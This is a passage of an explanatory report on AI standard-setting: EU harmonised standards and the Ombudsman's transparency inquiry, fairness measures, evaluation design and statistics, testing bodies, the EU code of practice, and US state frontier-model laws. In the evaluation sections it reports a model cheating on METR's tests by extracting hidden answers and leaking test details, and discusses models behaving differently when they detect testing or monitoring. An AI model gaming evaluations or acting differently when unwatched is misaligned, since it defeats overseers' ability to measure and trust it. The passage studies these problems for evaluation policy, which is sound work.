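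In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and assess the final drafts, but maintained that the bodies were responsible for their own internal rules. The rest of its defence concerned access to information and is weak in parts.

The Commission said it could not release minutes or affiliations because it did not hold them. The law on access to documents applies only to what an institution holds, and CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's papers on their own platform. A few Commission officials can log in to that platform and read the papers while supervising the committee, but a citizen who asks the Commission for the same papers gets nothing. Under the code of conduct, experts who use information from a meeting beyond what is in the official minutes may not reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people represent.

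The Commission also argued that rules for expert groups do not suit standards committees. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which an engineer employed by an AI provider could not do, so the committee would lose people it needs. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since an engineer can state her employer's name on a public list and stay on the committee. The Commission replied to the idea of publishing members' names or documents that someone would first have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. It also cited the harm that releasing working papers would do to those bodies' commercial interests. That is a reason to withhold drafts, but hardly a reason to withhold a list of members' employers.

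In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter signed on 30 April and published in May, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored JTC 21 and tried to make it inclusive, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards that the Commission has cited, but has never decided whether that interest could extend to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal instruments the Commission has to demand more openness.

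The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She had asked the Commission to act on how openly the standards bodies develop the AI standards. Her requests are not binding, though she can report a refusal to the European Parliament. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it writes the requests for standards and can attach conditions to them, as it did with the six-monthly reports. It could add a condition that CEN and CENELEC publish each expert's employer without any change in the law. This would come late for EN 18286, but most of the other standards are still unfinished.

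### Fundamental rights in a technical standard

In 2023 the Commission requested standards that would help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman concluded in her opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission has acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law may look like a new challenge. The ANEC and BEUC proposal described earlier would bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting fundamental rights.

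A hypothetical recruitment tool illustrates the difficulty. Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 in A and 200 in B are qualified. In each group, the tool invites 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and mistakenly invites 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

- In group A it invites 320 qualified and 60 unqualified people, 380 in all.
- In group B it invites 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people, 240 in all.

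The tool makes errors at the same rate for both groups, so it treats them equally on that measure, but it invites 38 per cent of group A and only 24 per cent of group B. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people invited and *f* the share of unqualified people invited, the tool invites *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f* of the group. Because *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between them is the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), here 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the tool is no better than chance.

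A committee that set a limit on bias would have to choose which kind of equality to require. Requiring equal invitation rates would force the provider to treat equally qualified people differently depending on their group, while requiring equal error rates would mean accepting the gap of 14 points. Better measurement cannot settle this choice, and even who counts as "qualified" may be disputed, since an employer's view may reflect past discrimination. EU equality law does not set a formula either. A judge asks whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means, and the answer can differ from one job to another.

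The Commission's checklist makes it harder for JTC 21 to write a standard on discrimination. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 chose one measure of equality and set a limit, it would be interpreting the law on discrimination. If it left the choice to providers, two companies could correctly test the same tool and reach opposite results.

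A standard could instead set a procedure, requiring the provider to calculate several measures of bias, explain which one it relies on and why, and keep the explanation for inspectors. An inspector can check objectively whether the provider did these things. But a provider that followed the procedure would then have the presumption of conformity, so an inspector who thought the result unfair would have to prove it. Rejected applicants would still have their rights under equality law. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* that a presumption that lets a product circulate does not decide a claim for breach of contract, and a claim for discrimination presumably deserves at least as much protection. But an applicant who never learns how the tool ranked her is unlikely to bring a claim.

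Defenders of the standards can rightly reply that product committees have always made choices of this kind and never dealt only with facts. The European Charter also protects life and physical integrity, and an oven committee that settles on 65 °C accepts a thousand burns a year. But everyone on the oven committee agrees on what a burn is and that fewer would be better, and they disagree only about how much to spend on preventing them. With the recruitment tool, people disagree about what counts as harm, and reducing one kind of unequal treatment increases another, so more money for testing would not bring them closer together.

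If harmonised standards left out rights altogether, the provider of the recruitment tool would decide on its own what equality means. No notified body would check its answer before sale, and, unlike JTC 21, it would not have to hear from a trade union or an equality body first. The ban that ANEC and BEUC want therefore makes sense only if a public authority decides instead. Article 41 already allows this, since it names inadequate protection of fundamental rights as a reason for common specifications. The Commission could use it to settle which measures of bias count for recruitment, after a vote by the member states, and leave JTC 21 to specify how to calculate those measures.

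## What an AI evaluation standard decides, and who writes it

An AI evaluation standard sets how testers examine an AI system, how they score and report the results, or what result counts as acceptable. A standard on accuracy or robustness for the AI Act will have to include methods for testing for these properties. Few formal evaluation standards exist. Government institutes, companies and non-profit groups publish most of the written rules as guidance, and testers decide many other questions themselves.

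### The choices inside an evaluation

Suppose a travel company books flights with an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. The company wants to know whether the agent buys tickets that customers have not approved. A complete evaluation standard would settle seven things.

| Choice | For the booking agent | What kind of choice it is |
|---|---|---|
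| Subject | Unapproved purchases, wrong dates or unfair treatment of some customers | Acceptable risk, because it determines which harms count |
| Effort | Ordinary requests only, or attempts to trick the agent | Mostly measurement, but testers must assume how determined a misuser would be |
| Number of runs | 60 test bookings or 300 | Both |
| Scoring | The final booking only, or every step the agent took | Measurement, once the subject is settled |
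| Combining results | The average, or the worst case | Both |
| Threshold | How many unapproved purchases are tolerable | Acceptable risk |
| Publication | The score alone, or the settings and full records too | Neither, but it determines who can check the rest |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed international guidance on these choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine governments and the EU, wrote it for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer. It asks them to define precisely what they are testing before they start. In its example of a hiring application, an employer might want a tool that rarely misses strong candidates, or one that rarely lets weak candidates through, depending on the objectives of the business. Rejected applicants might choose differently,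 but in this example they have no part in the decision.

What gets tested also depends on who is testing. The US government's AI testing centre measures skill in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and checks for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemical and biological fields, according to a presentation by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (2026). Even a thorough evaluation of a model's ability to write software does not measure whether it treats mortgage applicants fairly. In March 2026, 18 civil society groups asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement of its testing guidance and to encourage separate tests for areas such as housing and lending, according to EPIC (2026), one of the signatories.

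Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak, so the Network advises testers to adjust prompts and settings, using different questions from those that produce the final score. Without this separation, testers may tune the prompts to the particular questions and overestimate the model. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. This leaves few questions for the final score in a small test, only 20 to 30 out of 100, and the Network acknowledges that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages.

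Testers can change a score considerably by how they combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test and makes five attempts at each.

- If testers average all the attempts, the model scores 30 per cent.
- If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, it scores about 83 per cent.
- If at least three attempts must succeed, it scores about 16 per cent.

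Each of these figures is valid. The second suits a test of dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until it succeeds. The first figure matters more to a customer who needs the agent to book the right flight in one attempt.

Scoring the booking agent by the final result alone would miss some of its errors. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that earlier methods checked only whether the flight was correctly booked, so testers could overlook a serious mistake on the way. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Kapoor and his colleagues at Princeton University, makes a related argument. Of two agents that each succeed 70 per cent of the time, one may always fail on the same tasks, which its owner can then keep away from it, while the other may fail on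 different tasks each time, which is much harder to manage. In the group's study of 14 leading models, reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

### Sixty runs or three hundred

Suppose the booking agent makes no unapproved purchase in 60 test bookings. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on a share *p* of bookings, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 4.9 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

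For *n* clean runs the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, so with 300 clean runs it is about 1 per cent. If the travel company handles 100,000 bookings a month, a clean 60-run test cannot rule out nearly 5,000 unapproved purchases a month, and a clean 300-run test cannot rule out nearly 1,000. A committee that writes "60 runs without a failure" into a standard is therefore deciding how much risk customers should bear, much as the oven committee did when it chose 65 °C. If the standard requires no failures but doesn't specify the number of runs, the developer makes that decision, and could choose ten runs, which even if all clean are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent.

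Requiring more runs has a drawback besides cost, because a fairly safe agent becomes more likely to fail the test by bad luck.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 60 clean runs | Chance of passing with 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 94 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 55 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | Almost none |

The 300-run test rejects about a quarter of agents that would make only 100 unapproved purchases a month, while the 60-run test passes more than half of those that would make 1,000. A committee can reduce both errors by requiring still more runs and allowing a few failures, but the extra runs cost money. With a fixed budget, it has to choose between protecting customers from bad agents and protecting developers from unlucky results.

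The Princeton group noted that NIST's draft guidance on automated tests treats the number of runs per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in its own study. Five runs can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, but they are far too few to show that it is safe on any one task. Even if all five succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45 per cent.

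The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs of the same simple booking would reveal little about complicated trips. NIST's statistical work on evaluations distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and the margin of error is larger for the second. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The Network regards measuring this as an open research problem when the model's output does not mention that it may be in a test. If an agent buys unapproved tickets only when it detects no monitoring, repeating the test will not expose this behavior.

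### Three scores for one model

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR calculates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

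When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

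| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a standard had required extra safeguards for any model with an estimated horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under the last two rules but not the first.

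Each rule has a defect. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at software. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the problem honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Someone who wants to know whether a model will get round the restrictions on its work should instead record the theft as a sign of danger.

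Even so, a rule fixed in advance is better than one chosen afterwards, because testers who already know the scores can choose the rule that gives the result they want. METR applied its usual rule but also published the other two results, so readers could see how much the figure depended on the rule. It considered none of the figures robust, and relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. That judgement may well be right, but it rested partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was judging.

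METR also believes that the wording of instructions can change how often models cheat. The US centre reached a similar view after searching its own test records, and NIST published the lessons in late 2025. In one cybersecurity test, the centre had barred models from looking up further details of a software flaw, although human researchers would routinely download the program and inspect it. It rewrote the instructions to allow this but prohibit searching for ready-made attacks. It now runs coding tests without internet access and allows access to selected sites in cybersecurity tests. The centre suggests that testers find and discard rule-breaking attempts where they are rare, and score them as failures where they are common. METR's standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, so two experienced testers could score the same attempt differently.

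### The formal committee and the government institutes

The closest counterpart to the oven committee is SC 42, the subcommittee on artificial intelligence that ISO and the IEC created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which have the deciding votes. ANSI runs its secretariat, and the experts' employers generally pay for their time, so the earlier questions about industry's share of the seats apply here too. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. Its 2022 specification on classifiers, systems that sort cases into categories, describes how to calculate and report measures such as accuracy but does not set a pass mark. In 2025 it published requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It and the ISO/IEC software engineering subcommittee are also working on a series of documents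 about testing AI.

NIST has tried to let more people take part in the early stage of such work through "zero drafts", texts that it writes with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. In 2025 it invited feedback on the outline of a zero draft on AI testing that was meant to fit with ISO/IEC standards. Someone without a seat on a national committee could therefore influence the text before it reached SC 42, which would be free to change it.

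The US testing centre, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings. Others expect closer ties with the White House to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

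An elected president's office has a better claim than CAISSI's engineers to decide how much risk the public should accept, but it has no special ability to judge whether a test was fair. An informal reporting line leaves no record of which of these judgments the office influenced. If CAISSI published its test results before officials decided how to respond, outsiders could distinguish the test findings from the decision about risk.

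The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, has about eight times CAISSI's budget. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It influences practice by publishing methods and free software, but it is not a regulator and sets no binding thresholds. The Network refers evaluators to the Institute's elicitation protocol and mentions Inspect, the Institute's testing software, as one way to run evaluations consistently.

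The British institute, CAISSI and their counterparts in other countries founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its current members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The July 2026 document covers only automated tests and leaves out how to interpret the results, so it contains no thresholds. It builds mainly on a NIST draft from January 2026 and refers readers to that draft for detail on most steps. A draft can gain authority in this way before it is final.

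### Private testers and consortia

METR is funded by donations and has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models. It still depends on developers for access. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, and METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An earlier METR report on another OpenAI model carried the same notice.

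Developers have fair reasons to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI gave METR unusual access, including to the model's unedited reasoning. But the company under test decides who may test it and on what terms, which is the weakness of this arrangement. The Associated Press also noted that large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

MLCommons is a consortium of technology companies, universities and other organisations that is best known for benchmarks of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test of how often chatbots give harmful answers to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Unlike the Network, MLCommons set thresholds. It gives its top grade to systems that answer fewer than 0.1 per cent of prompts unsafely, and sets the lower grades by comparison with existing models. By the formula above, a tester would need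 about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that a system meets the top threshold, and AILuminate has enough prompts for this. However, some members of the consortium that set the threshold sell chatbots themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum has an even narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined later, and the members fund it. In 2025 it published reports on how companies assess dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. The reports describe what leading developers consider good practice, and few other organisations have tested such powerful models. But a strict standard would delay the members' own products.

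### Comments, answers and appeals

CAISSI invites the widest comment on its guidance. It gave the public 60 days to respond to its draft on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for views from users of test reports as well as testers. However, CAISSI said in the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that it "does not plan to publish this feedback", although the emails could still be obtained through a public records request. The public can read the Princeton group's comment and the civil rights letter because the senders published them. NIST's practice varies. It accepted comments on an earlier draft through a public federal docket as well as by email, according to its page for *Guidelines* (2024).

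An agency must respond to significant objections when it issues a regulation, but not when it issues guidance, and nobody can appeal against guidance. CAISI may also consult some groups more closely than others. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on its October 2026 practices for handling incidents in training and testing. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the task group is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. An earlier workshop on the same subject drew more than 400 people, including some from civil society.

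| Body | Who can comment | Who gets an answer | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies and category A liaisons | National bodies |
| CAISSI | Anyone, on published drafts | Nobody is entitled to one | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | No standing procedure | Nobody is entitled to one | Nobody |
| International Network | The 2026 document mentions no public consultation | Nobody is entitled to one | Nobody |
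| METR | The developer, which reviews reports based on its confidential information | No public procedure | Nobody |
| MLCommons | Mainly members and participants in its working groups | No public duty | Companies can challenge each other's results in its speed benchmarks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No public duty | Nobody |

SC 42 offers the strongest rights, but only to those who can act through a national body, and it works slowly. Among the faster bodies, only CAISSI routinely invites comments from the general public, and it does not have to answer them. By Bovens's definition, the British institute and CAISSI are accountable to the ministers who fund them and can question and replace their directors, but this gives no recourse to an outsider who thinks 60 runs are too few.

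### Whether the field is ready for standards

Many evaluators think it is too early to set fixed rules. The NIST draft describes AI measurement as a rapidly developing science. A test can stop being useful within months, because most leading models score too highly for the results to distinguish them or because the questions get into training data. An ISO project may run for 36 months before it reaches a final vote. A standard based on the tests of 2026 could therefore oblige companies in 2029 to report numbers that no longer mean anything, giving customers false confidence. METR, an experienced tester, could not say whether a widely watched figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270, which supports the view that fixed rules are premature.

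NIST has responded partly by offering methods instead of fixed tests. Its August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, lets organisations build their own assessments in four stages rather than rely on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. Flexible methods go out of date more slowly, but if two companies design their own assessments, their results may not be comparable.

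The reply to the argument from immaturity is that testers make all these choices, including how many times to run the test and what to do with cheating attempts, whether or not anyone writes them down. Outsiders can object to the number 60 if it is in a written rule, but they may never see an unwritten one. During its review, the US centre discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, with internet access while other testers ran it without. The test's documentation stated no clear preference, so the centre found this out by reading transcripts the others had posted. Anyone who compared the published scores before then might have been comparing results obtained under different conditions.

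If written rules reveal the exact questions and threshold, a developer can train its model to pass without making it safer. Testers can limit this by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret. NIST does so in a programme launched in July 2026, scoring models on data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy makes errors in the questions harder for outsiders to find. The Princeton group found that mistakes in one test's answer key had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

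The two positions conflict less if committees treat the seven choices separately. Elicitation and cheating change with each generation of models, so guidance that CAISSI or the Network can revise every few months suits them better than a formal standard. Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate from clean runs does not depend on AI. A committee could already require every report to state the number of runs, that upper bound, the treatment of cheating and the results under other treatments. METR voluntarily disclosed the last two in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

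It is harder to decide who should set thresholds, because better measurement alone cannot settle them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026), whose proposal for licensed private regulators appeared earlier, argue that many decisions about AI are "deeply value-laden" and should belong to publicly accountable actors. They call the reliance on industry for such choices a "democratic deficit". Clark works for Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but here he argues against leaving the decisions to companies like his own.

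The International Telecommunication Union already approves routine standards through a fast procedure and those with policy or regulatory implications through a slower, more formal one. In 2020 China Telecom proposed a standard on facial recognition in video surveillance and wanted to use the fast procedure. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* recounts that the European Commission objected that the draft needed the slower procedure because it covered uses such as tracking people's movements but had no privacy safeguards. The United States, Canada and Australia shared the concern, and the proposal stalled. The clauses of an AI evaluation standard could be divided in a similar way, with engineers deciding how to count failures and a public authority approving the maximum number allowed. Someone would still have to notice that a technical-looking clause, such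 as the required number of runs, also needs the authority's approval.

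## How AI evaluation standards and codes gain legal weight

An AI evaluation standard, such as a rule that a booking agent must complete 300 test bookings without error, binds nobody until a law, a contract or a court attaches a consequence to it. For high-risk systems in the EU, citation of a harmonised standard will do that. Rules for testing the most advanced models have gained legal weight mainly through a European code of practice and a group of American state laws.

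### The European code of practice

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Article 53 requires all these providers to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Code of Practice fills the gap until harmonised standards for these duties exist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

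The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code of practice. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts began work in September 2024 and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

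The code therefore took a little over nine months, while EN 18286 took nearly three years and five months. The faster schedule meant shorter comment periods. Participants received the second draft on 19 December 2024 and had until 15 January to respond, whereas an ISO enquiry lasts 12 weeks. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had had little time since the first round of comments and had concentrated on clarifications and essential details. In the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the text was still not as clear and coherent as the final version should be.

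Outsiders could join this process more easily than they can join JTC 21, because they did not have to go through a national standards body. Anyone can also download the code for free. But participants could only comment. Nobody voted, and the experts did not have to answer each objection, as an ISO committee must do for national bodies. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. When the Commission published the code, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen urged providers to sign and called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Authors' and publishers' organisations, which had also taken part, criticised the code later that month.

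The Commission had more control over the code than it has over a standard, because it chose the authors, ran the meetings and judged the result. No national body could vote the text down. This control makes the Commission easier to hold responsible for the code. The European Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, but she could examine how the Commission ran the drafting.

In the code's safety and security chapter, providers promise to use up-to-date methods to draw out a model's abilities and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. But the code leaves the most important choice to the providers, who each define their own levels of risk and explain which ones they accept. Article 56 of the act mentions performance indicators "as appropriate", which could have supplied common figures, but the chairs had dropped them by the third draft. That draft had 18 commitments,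 and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* counts 12 in the final text. The drop alone does not show that the chairs weakened the code, because they may have merged some commitments.

### Signing and refusing

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was adequate. The Commission gave its assessment as an opinion. Article 56 of the AI Act also lets it approve a code through an implementing act, which would give the code general validity in the EU, and LexBlog had expected one to follow. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions the two confirmations but no implementing act. EU courts can annul an implementing act but not an opinion, so the form of approval affects who can go to court.

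A provider that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity, which under the act comes only from harmonised standards and common specifications, because it does not shift the burden of proof to the European Commission. The Commission promises in its *General FAQ* (2025) to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and to treat those that need time to carry it out as acting in good faith.

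A provider that refuses to sign the code must show and explain how it complies by other means, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list.

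Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaches of the AI Act, and breaking a commitment in the code of practice is not necessarily a breach. But the act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, so signing may lead to a smaller fine.

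Signatories to the code can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A revision therefore cannot change a company's commitments without the company's agreement, much as a standards committee cannot change an American regulation that adopts a fixed edition of its standard.

Interpretation is a less visible way of changing the code. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the code coherently. Outside groups have no right to a seat on it. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. According to its abstract, the report uses the methods lawyers apply to legislation, such as considering the ordinary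 meaning, context and purpose of the words. It also offers a detailed checklist. The report does not bind anyone, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the regulator has reason to follow the checklist.

### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws are nearly identical, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard.

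California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) each require the developer to publish a safety framework and keep to it. Under SB 53, as reproduced by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate website, has almost the same clause but asks for the description "in detail". The enacted text of the Illinois law, published by the state's General Assembly, also includes the clause.

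The clause names no standard and does not require developers to adopt one. A standard gains force only if a developer writes it into its own framework, because breaking the framework can lead to a civil penalty. In Illinois, a developer that promises to run every safety test 300 times, as a published guideline recommends, but runs some of them only 60 times could pay up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A competitor that promised nothing about the number of runs could run each test ten times without penalty. A developer can also lower its promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The same time limit applies in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

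This arrangement rewards vague promises, though publication partly counters that because customers and journalists can compare frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stronger federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from industry practice. That would remove the reward for vagueness, but an agency would have to decide when methods are stable enough to become standards.

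### The Illinois audit

Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. An auditor can therefore find that a company fully followed a weak framework.

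The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body approves the choice. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules that a board of the accountants' professional institute writes for audits of company accounts. They cover matters such as independence and evidence, but not how hard a tester should try to draw out a model's abilities. Until somebody writes comparable rules for AI, the first few auditors will largely determine what counts as best practice.

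Section 17 of the Illinois act also requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the act's. A developer can declare that it will follow a designated document instead. It then complies with the act to the extent that it meets that document, and violates the act if it fails to meet it. Federal guidance could thus become binding on a company that chooses to follow it. NIST's testing guidance would not qualify on its own, because a designated document must also cover incident reporting and require independent audits.

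### California's auditors and verification bodies

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who check AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency administers both.

Under AB 1405, the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system, where these are available, and list the ones they use, such as those of ISO or NIST. This makes following voluntary standards a legal duty for auditors, though not for developers. The law does not name a body to decide which standards are widely recognised, so disputes over this will probably arise when somebody reports an auditor for misconduct, after which the agency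 can remove the auditor from the registry. The agency must also publish a statement that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and allows it to suspend or end a designation. According to the enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider existing standards from government agencies and standards bodies, among other things. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer and labour groups are among those it "shall consult as appropriate", so the agency can decide whether to ask them.

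SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions would have given such bodies far more power. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves a version in which California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This resembled the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis.

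Legislators enacted neither idea. Dropping the presumption benefited the public, because a person harmed by a certified model would have had to overcome the judgement of an organisation the developer had paid. But the enacted law gives developers little reason to seek an audit, since a negligence court would probably have considered one even without the law.

| Law | Reference to outside standards | Outside checker | Who approves the checker |
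|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer describes how it incorporates them | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, in detail | The same | Nobody |
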